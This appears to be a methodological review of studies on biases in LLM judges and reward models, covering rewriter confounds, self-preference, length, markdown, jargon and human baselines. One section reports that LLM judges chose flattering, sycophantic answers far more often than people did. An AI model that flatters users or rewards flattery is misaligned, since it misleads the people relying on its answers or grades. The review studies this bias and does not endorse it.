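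Suppose the misspelled responses in these pairs were the originals, and an evaluator asked a rewriter to make them more polite. If the rewriter also corrected the spelling, Llama-3.1-8B would rate the polite versions as less biased, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the difference to politeness.

These judges were looking for stereotypes, not choosing the better of two answers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a preference test. The effect could well be larger there, because spelling is a legitimate part of writing quality. But chatbot answers contain few typos to correct, so tidying matters most when people wrote the originals, as with film reviews and student essays.

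### The rewriter's own phrasing

A rewriter also leaves its own habits in the text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a passage. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The chatbots differed largely in word choice, and the differences persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarized the passage.

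Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, measured how much of this signature survives a rewrite. A classifier trained to recognize seven models from their summaries of financial risks named the right one 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after paraphrasing by a different model, and 29.0%, about twice chance, after a rewrite in the style of human company filings.

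Paraphrasing changed the traces of the original model but did not remove them. When Armstrong trained another classifier with examples of the same kinds of rewriting, it identified the original model more than 99% of the time. A separate test also distinguished the rewrites from human-written text almost perfectly, though the task was easier because the human texts were extracts from filings rather than summaries. A judge may therefore respond to traces of either the original model or the one that rewrote the answer.

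### Does it matter which model does the rewriting?

Some judges favor text that they or closely related models wrote. This tendency, called self-preference, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better, for example when GPT-4o compares its own answers with those of a much smaller model.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, deal with this by comparing the judge with other judges. A model compares its own answers with another model's, and three outside models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, judge the same pairs. Their combined verdict, the "gold judgment", stands in for the truth. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. The measure of self-preference, called the DBG score, is

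DBG = (how often the judge picks its own answer) − (how often the gold judgment picks that answer)

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the gold judgment preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. The score is the difference, −2.2 percentage points, so Qwen shows no self-preference in this comparison, although the 52.3% alone would suggest mild self-preference.

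Chen and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and repeated the test without DeepSeek-V3 among the gold judges. The scores they highlight all fell:

| Judge | New style of both answers | DBG before | DBG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
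| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

With 500 prompts, the smallest of these drops amounts to four verdicts, while the largest amounts to almost sixty.

Chen and colleagues take the drops as evidence that style drives part of the preference, since the judge can no longer pick out its own answer by style once both answers are attractive or both are humorous. But DeepSeek-V3 also replaced each model's usual vocabulary and sentence structure, and it may have corrected errors or altered facts. To check the content, they plotted numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting and found that they largely overlapped, but such a plot is too coarse to reveal a lost fact or an added hedge. A useful control would be to have DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase both answers without giving them a new style. If the scores fell just as far, the new style would not be what caused the drops.

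The DBG score can also fall for a reason unrelated to self-preference. In an invented example, a weak judge guesses, and so picks its own answers half the time. If the gold judgment picks them only 30% of the time, because they are worse, the judge gets a DBG score of 20 without favoring itself. If a strong rewriter then repairs some of the bad answers, and the gold judgment picks them 43% of the time, the score falls to 7. These numbers resemble the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. The choice of gold judges also affects the score. In the main experiment, which used all three gold judges, the two Llama models scored 0.4 and 21.6. Leaving out DeepSeek-V3 apparently moved each score by 2.9 points, more than the rewriting moved the larger model's score.

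Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, provide better evidence that wording matters. They used reading-comprehension questions with known answers and focused on cases where the judge had answered wrongly and its competitor correctly. When another model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, judges recognized and chose their own answers less often. Human raters found the edited answers equal in quality to the originals, and the same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

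Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-recognition and self-preference both went up, although self-preference should have fallen further if only wording mattered. Their explanation is that once the wording no longer differs, the judge goes by which answer it agrees with, and it usually agrees with its own. This fits the DeepSeek-V3 experiment, where some self-preference remained after the rewriting. But a full paraphrase is a much bigger edit than substituting two synonyms, and if it damaged the competitor's correct answer, the judge would also have chosen that answer less often.

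Rewriters also differ in how much they change. In the essay experiment, GPT-5 mini moved the drafts furthest from their original meaning and Claude Haiku moved them least. Wu and colleagues repeated part of their test with a second rewriter, Gemma-4-31B, and one of the eleven judges. Cautious rewriting had almost the same effect with both rewriters. Rewriting to impress reviewers lowered the judge's confidence in refuted claims by 2.1 points with the first rewriter but only 0.3 points with the second. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be chance, but a result from a single rewriter could still depend partly on which rewriter was used.

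### Rewriting only one of the two answers

When a language model rewrites one answer in a pair and leaves the other alone, the answers differ in authorship as well as in the target feature. Suppose GPT-4o pads an answer that a person wrote, and a judge from the same model family prefers the padded version. That preference could come from the added length or from GPT-4o's style. If it comes from the style, the same judge would appear to favor brevity when GPT-4o shortens the answer instead. Authorship is therefore a systematic part of the error ε, and its effect varies between judges. A benchmark that ranks judges by bias may partly rank them by how closely they are related to the rewriting model.

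An experiment with résumés suggests how large the effect of authorship can be. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) removed the opening summaries from 2,245 human-written résumés and had language models write new ones from the rest of each document. Each model then compared its own summaries with the human ones. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, they found that the major models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own about 91% of the time. The models wrote their summaries without seeing the human ones, so part of the gap may come from differences in which facts were mentioned. The gap would probably be smaller if the models had rewritten the same text.

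Using a rewriter from a different family than the judge may not solve the problem. GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences for its own summaries over human ones, but Xu and colleagues found no consistent preference when it compared them with other models' summaries. It may have favored machine-written prose in general. If so, any rewriter would give the edited version an advantage over an original written by a person. An unrelated rewriter is more helpful when a language model also wrote the original, though DeepSeek-V3 did prefer its own summaries to those of two other models.

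Having the same model rewrite both answers removes most of the difference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for every version of their conference papers, and one of their reviewers was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any bias this reviewer had toward Claude's prose applied to both versions and largely cancelled out. Such a bias cancels out completely only if the rewriter leaves equally strong traces in both texts. In these papers, between 57% and 80% of the sentences were unchanged, depending on the version, so some versions contained about twice as much of Claude's writing as others.

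## Does a judge prefer length, or what the extra words say?

When one model rewrites both answers, the effects of its phrasing largely cancel out. The effects of length and content are much harder to separate. As the exercise pair showed, extra words add either information, which a judge can reasonably reward, or filler, which it can reasonably penalize. Shortening an answer also changes its content, because even a good summary, like those RM-Bench uses as short answers, leaves something out.

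Whether extra words count as filler depends on the question. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how much chatbots write beyond what a question requires. They chose 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a request for the capital of Australia. For each prompt they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest one that is still correct and clear, and counted every character beyond its length as excess:

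excess = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal sufficient answer)

If they kept disagreeing about the minimal answer to a prompt, they rewrote the prompt or dropped it. Many of the prompts used to test judges would have to be rewritten or dropped under that rule. "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" has no single shortest adequate answer, because one reader wants three benefits and another also wants to know how much to exercise. For such questions, deciding which words are filler requires judging the quality of the answer, which is the LLM judge's own task.

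### Expansions and truncations

Soumik tested judges with both lengthened and shortened answers. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expansion that Soumik intended to add only filler. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. For another 25 pairs, Soumik started with thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each one at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length, which left an average of 182 words.

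The expansion score runs from −1 (always the shorter answer) to +1 (always the longer one). On the truncation pairs, accuracy is the share of verdicts for the complete answer. Judges that responded to only one thing would get these results:

| What the judge responds to | Expansion score | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +1 | 1.00 |
| Quality, if filler is harmless | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quality, if filler is a fault | −1 | 1.00 |
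| Brevity | −1 | 0 |

The truncation pairs therefore can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. They can only reveal a judge that favors short answers no matter what is missing. The expansion pairs do separate length from quality, but the right verdict on them is debatable. Soumik's dataset lists a tie as the correct verdict, while according to the paper's analysis, a judge of quality should prefer the shorter answer.

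These are the judges' scores under a plain prompt, with the expansion scores from both the early and the corrected version of the paper:

| Judge | Expansion score, early version | Expansion score, corrected | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
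| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

The early version of the paper reported that every judge preferred concise answers. This result depended on the assumption that the first answer was always the longer one, but 16 "expansions" were shorter than their base answers. The paper's conclusion still says that every judge preferred concise answers, and an appendix still contains the old scores.

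Together, the two sets of scores make it possible to estimate how the judges behaved on the 16 failed expansions. Let a be the number of verdicts for the longer answer minus the number for the shorter one in the 34 pairs where the expansion worked, and let b be the same difference in the 16 pairs where it failed. Then

corrected score = (a + b)/50

early score = (a − b)/50

For Claude Sonnet 4, a + b = −6 and a − b = −38, so a = −22 and b = 16. Claude clearly favored the shorter answer when the expansion worked, but chose the longer answer in all 16 pairs where it failed. Llama and Gemini Pro also have b = 16, and Gemini Flash has b = 15. On the 34 pairs where the expansion worked, Llama favored the longer answer by 6 verdicts and Gemini Pro by 4, while Gemini Flash favored the shorter answer by 3 and GPT-4o by 7. Unlike Claude's margin of 22, these four margins could easily be due to chance.

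The positive scores in the corrected column therefore come mostly from pairs in which the rewriter did not lengthen the answer. If its output broke off early in those pairs, as Ballı's Turkish answers did, the judges were right to choose the base answer. Reading the 16 pairs would show whether this happened. The calculation is approximate, because three of the truncation accuracies also changed by one verdict between versions, which suggests that Soumik ran the judges again. Still, the evidence that three of the judges favor padding is much weaker than it appears from the corrected scores.

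The samples are also small. With 50 pairs, a judge that had no preference and never called a tie would score between about −0.28 and +0.28 in 95% of tests. That range includes the corrected scores of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash. With 25 truncation pairs, one verdict changes the accuracy by 0.04. The truncation test is also easy because more than half of the answer is missing. A judge that passes it might not detect the loss of one useful sentence.

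The judges' instructions also affected the scores. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's corrected expansion score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. With a longer prompt that also included a rubric, which Soumik ran in both orders, the scores rose to +0.28 and +0.14. The rubric's five criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, which longer answers may have more of, so a preference for length can come partly from the evaluator's own prompt.

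### Markdown in the first slot

The order of the answers also affected Soumik's test of formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content in markdown and in plain prose for 50 questions, and the markdown version always came first. The original scores, between 0.76 and 0.92 in favor of markdown, therefore included any preference for the first position. Soumik then showed the same pairs in the opposite order and averaged the results. The new scores are +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The paper's conclusion still gives the old range.

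The drop is surprising because the same judges had shown almost no position bias, at most 0.04, when the two answers were identical. But judges can easily call identical answers a tie, so that test may miss a position preference that appears only when the answers differ. Rerunning the judges may also account for part of the drop.

To find out whether people shared the preference for markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts, compared with 97% for Gemini Pro, 83% for Claude and 53% for GPT-4o. The two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and one of them had designed the study, so their average is a rough standard.

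The judges' preferences also varied by subject. Both Gemini Pro and Claude scored +1.00 on math questions, but only +0.25 and 0.00 on creative writing. This could mean that markdown makes technical answers easier to follow, in which case some of the preference is legitimate.

### Information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length mainly matters to judges because longer answers contain more information. They set out to explain the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. In their account, the judge picks the answer of higher quality, and quality has two parts:

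Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

Here x is the prompt and z is the answer. D is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer given the prompt, which tends to grow with length.

Hu and colleagues measure information mass by conditional entropy, a concept from information theory. The standard definition is

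H(Z | X) = −Σ p(x, z) log p(z | x)

The sum runs over all possible prompts and answers, and the result is the average unpredictability of an answer to someone who already knows the prompt. By this standard, repeating a sentence adds very little, because the second copy is easy to predict. The formula describes a whole distribution of answers, so Hu and colleagues measure actual texts with von Neumann entropy, a related quantity defined for matrices. Entropy does not measure usefulness, since a false or irrelevant detail can raise it as much as a helpful one.

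To test the theory, Hu and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A preview version of GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and also served as the judge. In one condition, they pasted GPT-4's answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%, whereas a judge that chose by length alone would have picked the tripled answer every time. But word-for-word repetition is easy to notice, so the result rules out only a very crude preference for length.

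In another test, GPT-4 wrote brief and comprehensive answers, and the judge compared both kinds with GPT-4's ordinary answers. The comprehensive answers won 65.8% of the time and the brief ones 16.0%. Ten reward models also ranked the comprehensive answers first, the ordinary ones second and the brief ones last.

People also preferred the comprehensive answers. In a study with 25 researchers and professionals who knew language models well, they won 61.6% of comparisons and the brief answers won 10.8%. The human judges favored the brief answers even less than GPT-4 did. If the goal is to match human preferences, GPT-4's preference against these brief answers can't count as a bias against brevity.

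Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers within five ranges of length and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Requested length (words) | Average length (words) | Entropy per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

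Length and entropy rise together in every row, so this test can't show which of them influences the judge. In the last row, the win rate falls even though both rise. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, since very long answers may be less consistent. That is plausible, but they vary desirability through prompts without measuring it separately, so it can be used to explain any result that information mass fails to predict.

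### Comparing answers of similar length

The five sets of answers became the references for AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that matches each answer with a reference of similar length. If a model answers in 450 words, the judge compares its answer with GPT-4's answer of 400 to 600 words. AdapAlpaca doesn't alter the model's answer.

Matching answers by length brought the judge's win rates closer to human ones. For three kinds of GPT-4 answer, the two differed by about one percentage point on average, compared with 3.5 to 5.2 points on the original benchmark. Length-controlled win rates, which correct for length statistically, differed from the human ones by much more.

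But the human verdicts also changed. The brief answers won 10.8% of human comparisons on the original benchmark and 29.6% against references of similar length. Length matching therefore removes something that people responded to, along with any excessive preference for length in the judge. It measures which model writes the better answer at a given length, but not whether the model chose a suitable length.

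The matching is also inexact. A 20-word answer falls in the lowest length range, where the references average 146 words. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length can change its meaning or quality, so the references may have unintended changes of their own.

AdapAlpaca helps show how much of a model's apparent improvement depends on length. Hu and colleagues compared versions of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the smallest version, DPO lengthened the average answer from 204 to 283 words and raised the win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 points on AdapAlpaca. For the largest version, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement remained when answers were matched for length.

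### More informative but wrong

If judges favor information, they should still prefer the more informative answer when both answers are the same length. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found this pattern in models that judge answers to questions about images. They call an answer informative if it adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one case, a model judged two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly said that the name wasn't visible, and the other invented a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the invented name, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, said that the image didn't show the name.

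To measure the problem, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. They then compared how often each judge agreed with the human choice in two groups of pairs:

informativeness bias = accuracy when people chose the more informative answer − accuracy when they chose the less informative one

On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a bias of 59.0 percentage points. Difficult questions alone can't explain 26.3%, because guessing would give about 50%. The same calculation with the longer answer in place of the more informative one gave a length bias of 32.9 points.

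Zou and colleagues then kept only pairs of nearly equal length. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the informativeness bias ranged from 31.6 to 60.6 points before this filtering and from 26.0 to 45.5 after it. For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, it fell from 59.0 to 44.6. Length may account for some of the original bias, but most of it remained when the answers were about equally long.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the preference for information is the root cause of length bias, which goes further than their evidence. The opposite test, comparing equally informative answers of different lengths, would be needed to show whether length has its own effect. Their labels also depend on GPT-4o's judgment of which answer is more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed, which is close to judging which looks better overall. Judges that tend to prefer the same answers as GPT-4o would seem biased toward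 informativeness even if they were responding to something else, such as a confident tone.

In an experiment with a different judging procedure, the judge corrected both answers against the image and merged the corrections into a reference text before comparing the answers. With this step, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points and its length bias from 32.9 to 20.3. This offers some further support for a common cause of the two biases, although the extra step may also have made the judge more careful in general. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to text-only judges, which have no image to check answers against.

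### Longer solutions to math problems

Math problems seem to offer a way around the difficulty, because a correct solution can be long or short. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used grade-school problems to test five reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers selected one correct and one incorrect solution. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution to be "much more verbose", instructing it to add explanation, thorough detail on each step and context, and to make the solution two to three times as long while keeping the same answer. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the verbose rewrites 477.

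The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The incorrect solution was never rewritten, so the second column compares a long correct solution with a much shorter wrong one.

| Reward model | Original correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
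| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, an older model from 2023, could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of ordinary length. Its accuracy rose by 34 points when the correct solutions were rewritten to be verbose, so it must have responded to something the rewriting added. Fein and colleagues interpret this as a preference for length, but the rewriting prompt also asked for explanation and context, and a fuller explanation can improve a math solution. Rewriting the incorrect solutions in the same way would show whether DeBERTa favors verbose solutions even when they are wrong. Also testing solutions padded with restatements, but no new explanation, would help separate length from content.

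The four newer models scored the wrong solution above the correct one in 15% to 25% of the original pairs, and in 29% to 44% of the pairs with a verbose correct solution. That is a failure for anyone who needs the right answer, whatever the cause. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove a preference for length from the training data had overcorrected. But a small model that has to triple the length of a solution may also add irrelevant remarks, or make a faulty step on the way to the same answer. A reward model that lowered the score for these flaws would be responding to quality, even if it gave them too much weight.

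Fein and colleagues also averaged each reward model's internal representations of the verbose and the original solutions, took the difference between the averages, and removed that component before the model computed its score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on the originals. This does not prove that length was responsible, because the component includes everything the verbose rewrites tend to share, such as extra explanation.

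Results on ordinary answers are more informative. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, removing the component reduced the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07. DeBERTa's scores therefore probably do depend on length, or on something closely correlated with it. Before any correction, the four newer models also scored longer answers higher on that benchmark, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Some of that difference may be deserved, because longer answers may be better. Still, a general penalty for length is unlikely to explain these models' low scores on the verbose math solutions. Something about the rewrites or about math is a more likely cause.

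## When is a preference for a format or tone a bias?

A judge that prefers a format or tone is judging correctly if that style makes the response a better answer to the request. A list of steps may be easier to follow than a paragraph, and a warm tone may suit someone who has just described a bereavement. An evaluator who expects an unbiased judge to call a tie between two responses with the same content is therefore assuming that style makes no difference to the reader. Even if a rewriter changed only the format, the evaluator would still have to determine whether the new format made the response better.

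### Should style count?

The case for ignoring style is strongest when the evaluator wants to know how capable a model is. A user can usually get a list or a friendlier tone by adding one sentence to the prompt, but such a request won't produce a fact that the model hasn't learned. A ranking that rewards formatting could therefore place a weak model with tidy answers above a strong one with plain answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues give another reason, warning that models trained on a preference for lists may use them even where an argument needs continuous prose.

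Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDEval*, make the opposite case. They regard good formatting as a skill and measure how well chatbots use markdown without instructions to do so. GPT-4o rewrites each answer in markdown, keeping the content the same if possible, and a program then compares the structure of the two versions:

score = 1 − d(r, r̂) / max(|r|, |r̂|)

Here r is the sequence of formatting tags in the original answer, r̂ is the sequence in the rewrite, and d is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. An answer scores close to 1 if it already has the structure GPT-4o would give it. The metric agreed with human preferences 84.1% of the time.

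Soumik tested judges on almost the same pairs, but treated a preference for the markdown version as a possible bias, while *MDEval* counts the missing markdown as a defect. Both can be right, because the value of formatting depends on the request and the display. Chen and colleagues chose prompts that are best answered with structure, such as how to make a paper airplane, and had in mind web chatbots, which display markdown as formatted text. In a plain text message, the same answer would be full of stray asterisks. An LLM judge receives the asterisks in either case, and its prompt rarely specifies what the user will see.

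### Comparing judges with people

Asking people is one way to decide which preferences are legitimate. Soumik defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share, and found in a small human check that people preferred markdown much less strongly than most judges did. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied a similar standard to five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

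Each feature had 100 queries. For length, structure and jargon, the queries came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The sycophancy queries were generated to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness queries were about research on language technology. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it, so both versions in a pair were rewrites.

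Three people judged each pair. They could choose either answer or a tie, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three LLM judges evaluated the same pairs, and two measures summarize the results:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − 1[Hᵢ]|

N is the number of pairs, and Δsᵢ is the model's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. Hᵢ means that most people preferred the version with more of the feature. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. A model can have the same skew as the human majority and still be badly miscalibrated. If each chose the longer answer in half of the pairs, but never in the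 same pairs, miscalibration would be 100%.

The table gives the averages for the four reward models. The last column, calculated from the published agreement rates, shows how often a single rater disagreed with the majority of three.

| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Reward models disagreed with the majority | One rater disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% | 19% |
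| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 28% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 23% |
| Sycophancy | less than people | about 50% | 41% | 26% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less | over 50% | 14% |

The figure for length follows from the average over all five features, 39.4%.

People liked the structured answers as much as the reward models did but disliked jargon much more, so by this comparison the reward models are biased toward jargon and not toward structure. On structure, the reward models disagreed with the majority less often than the average rater did. Without the human column, structure would look like by far the strongest bias, and jargon would not look like a bias because the reward models chose it slightly less than half the time.

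Low miscalibration on a popular feature such as structure doesn't show that a model can tell when a list is appropriate. If people chose the structured version in about 89.5% of pairs, a program that always chose it would disagree with them in only 10.5%, less often than the reward models did. For jargon, if the reward models' verdicts were unrelated to people's but both kept their overall skews, the two would disagree in about 48% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people slightly more often than that, so they apparently couldn't predict which jargon people would accept.

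The published prompt for removing structure is word for word the same as the one for removing flattery. If GPT-4o received that prompt, both versions in a pair may have kept their lists. But the lopsided human vote suggests that the versions did differ visibly, so this is probably only a printing error.

The three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it less often than people did, so a finding about flattery in one kind of grader may not hold for the other.

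Treating a shared preference as a bias can make a model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which the answer with a given feature, such as jargon, vagueness or structure, was always the wrong choice. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. The rise is small enough to be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the training taught the models to dislike lists that readers like.

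### What the human comparison controls for

People and models see the same two texts, including any changes that the rewriter made by accident. Suppose, as an approximation, that the effects of style and of off-target changes simply add up. Then

model's skew − people's skew = (style effect on model − style effect on people) + (off-target effect on model − off-target effect on people)

If the structured version also contains a useful extra fact, that fact may increase people's and the model's preference for it equally. In an invented example, the fact raises both rates of choosing the structured version by 15 points, to 85% for the model and 70% for people. The model's 85% overstates its preference for structure, but the gap between the two rates is 15 points with or without the fact. The gap is therefore a better measure of bias than the model's rate alone.

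The rewriter's off-target effects cancel only if people and the model respond to them equally, and they may not. A rater who spends a few minutes on a pair may miss a changed number that a model detects, and a model may favor phrasing typical of GPT-4o that doesn't influence human raters. In either case, part of the gap between human and model preferences would come from off-target effects but look like a bias toward the target feature.

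The results for jargon show why controlled pairs are still useful. In a sample of 2,500 ordinary pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon was more noticeable when isolated than when mixed with other differences, as it is in ordinary answers.

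### Whose preferences?

Human judgments do not provide a single standard. To test jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write one version for "a technically proficient audience" and another for non-experts. Their raters were members of the public, recruited through the research platform Prolific, who had not asked the questions themselves. Engineers asking about their own field might well have preferred the technical version.

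People with the same instructions also disagree, often for good reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections in which several annotators compared the same answers. Their preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in the first collection and 24% in the second. In a hand-labeled sample of these disagreements, length was a factor in 38% of cases from the first collection and 44% from the second, format in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

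A majority vote hides differences in taste among annotators. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 18% of the annotators in one dataset preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although the group as a whole strongly preferred lists. If each annotator always voted by that preference, a judge that always chose lists would agree with the majority of a random panel of three about 91% of the time, yet it would give nearly one person in five the format they like less.

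The human standard also changes with the setting. With length held constant, Movva and colleagues found that markdown formatting was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher on LMArena, the current name of Chatbot Arena. People there and on Reddit tended to prefer answers with flippant jokes, but the opposite was true in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. These are correlations in ordinary answers, so other features may contribute. Still, a judge that favors jokes could seem well calibrated when compared with one group of people and biased when compared with another.

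The rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report match a count that leaves out ties and evenly split votes (30 of 89 length pairs, or 33.7%, and 19 of 91 jargon pairs, or 20.9%). People saw no clear difference in the omitted pairs, so a model's consistent preference there would have been especially good evidence of bias. Zhang and colleagues tested one of the same reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On average, its scores still implied a 76% probability that the answer it favored was better, compared with 84% when people clearly agreed on a winner.

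On some of the remaining pairs, the raters' majority was narrow. The published agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing between two answers at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. Some of the dissenting votes may have been for a tie, but a judge can hardly be expected to match such labels closely.

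Finally, people may share a model's faults. Prolific's 2026 report, *The State of HUMAINE*, covers nearly 50,000 choices made by people who talked to two chatbots and chose between them. After adjusting for each chatbot's overall strength, Prolific found that an answer one standard deviation more flattering had 12% higher odds of winning. The figure is rough because language models scored the flattery. But if people do reward flattery a little, a judge that matched them exactly would have zero miscalibration and still reward flattery.

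*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether annotators' answers express preferences at all, arguing that people often construct an answer on the spot from whatever cues are available. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the paper's data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harm may be less stable than judgments of format, but the same check would be useful for any human baseline.

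### Vagueness is a change of content

The vagueness pairs cannot test style, whoever rates them, because the two answers in each pair make different claims. One prompt told GPT-4o to touch on many aspects of the topic "without providing enough detail about them", and the other told it to explain the most relevant aspect in depth. In the published example, about how researchers have studied systems that ask clarifying questions, the specific answer describes the shift to particular kinds of model and how to train them, while the vague one mentions that datasets, methods and applications exist.

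A reader who wants to learn something should normally prefer a specific answer to a vague one, even if both are equally fluent and long. If a model chooses the vague one, that is closer to misjudging what the answer offers than to a bias about style. But someone who asks for an overview, for example, may prefer breadth to depth.

Format is also a confound in this example, and a more familiar one. The vague answer is a series of labeled points and the specific one is ordinary prose, so a reward model that nearly always prefers structure might choose the vague answer for its layout. Because the questions required expertise, three of the researchers served as the human raters. They agreed with one another more than the raters of any other feature did, perhaps because they knew the subject, but they also knew what the pairs were meant to show.

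### One phrase in different passages

Another approach is to test whether a judge's preference changes when the passage calls for a different style. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, did this with one Mandarin construction, *bushi X, ershi Y*, or "not X, but Y". Its English counterpart is a well-known habit of chatbots. The Mandarin form was 2.5 to 9.2 times as dense in the output of five commercial models as in a collection of human writing.

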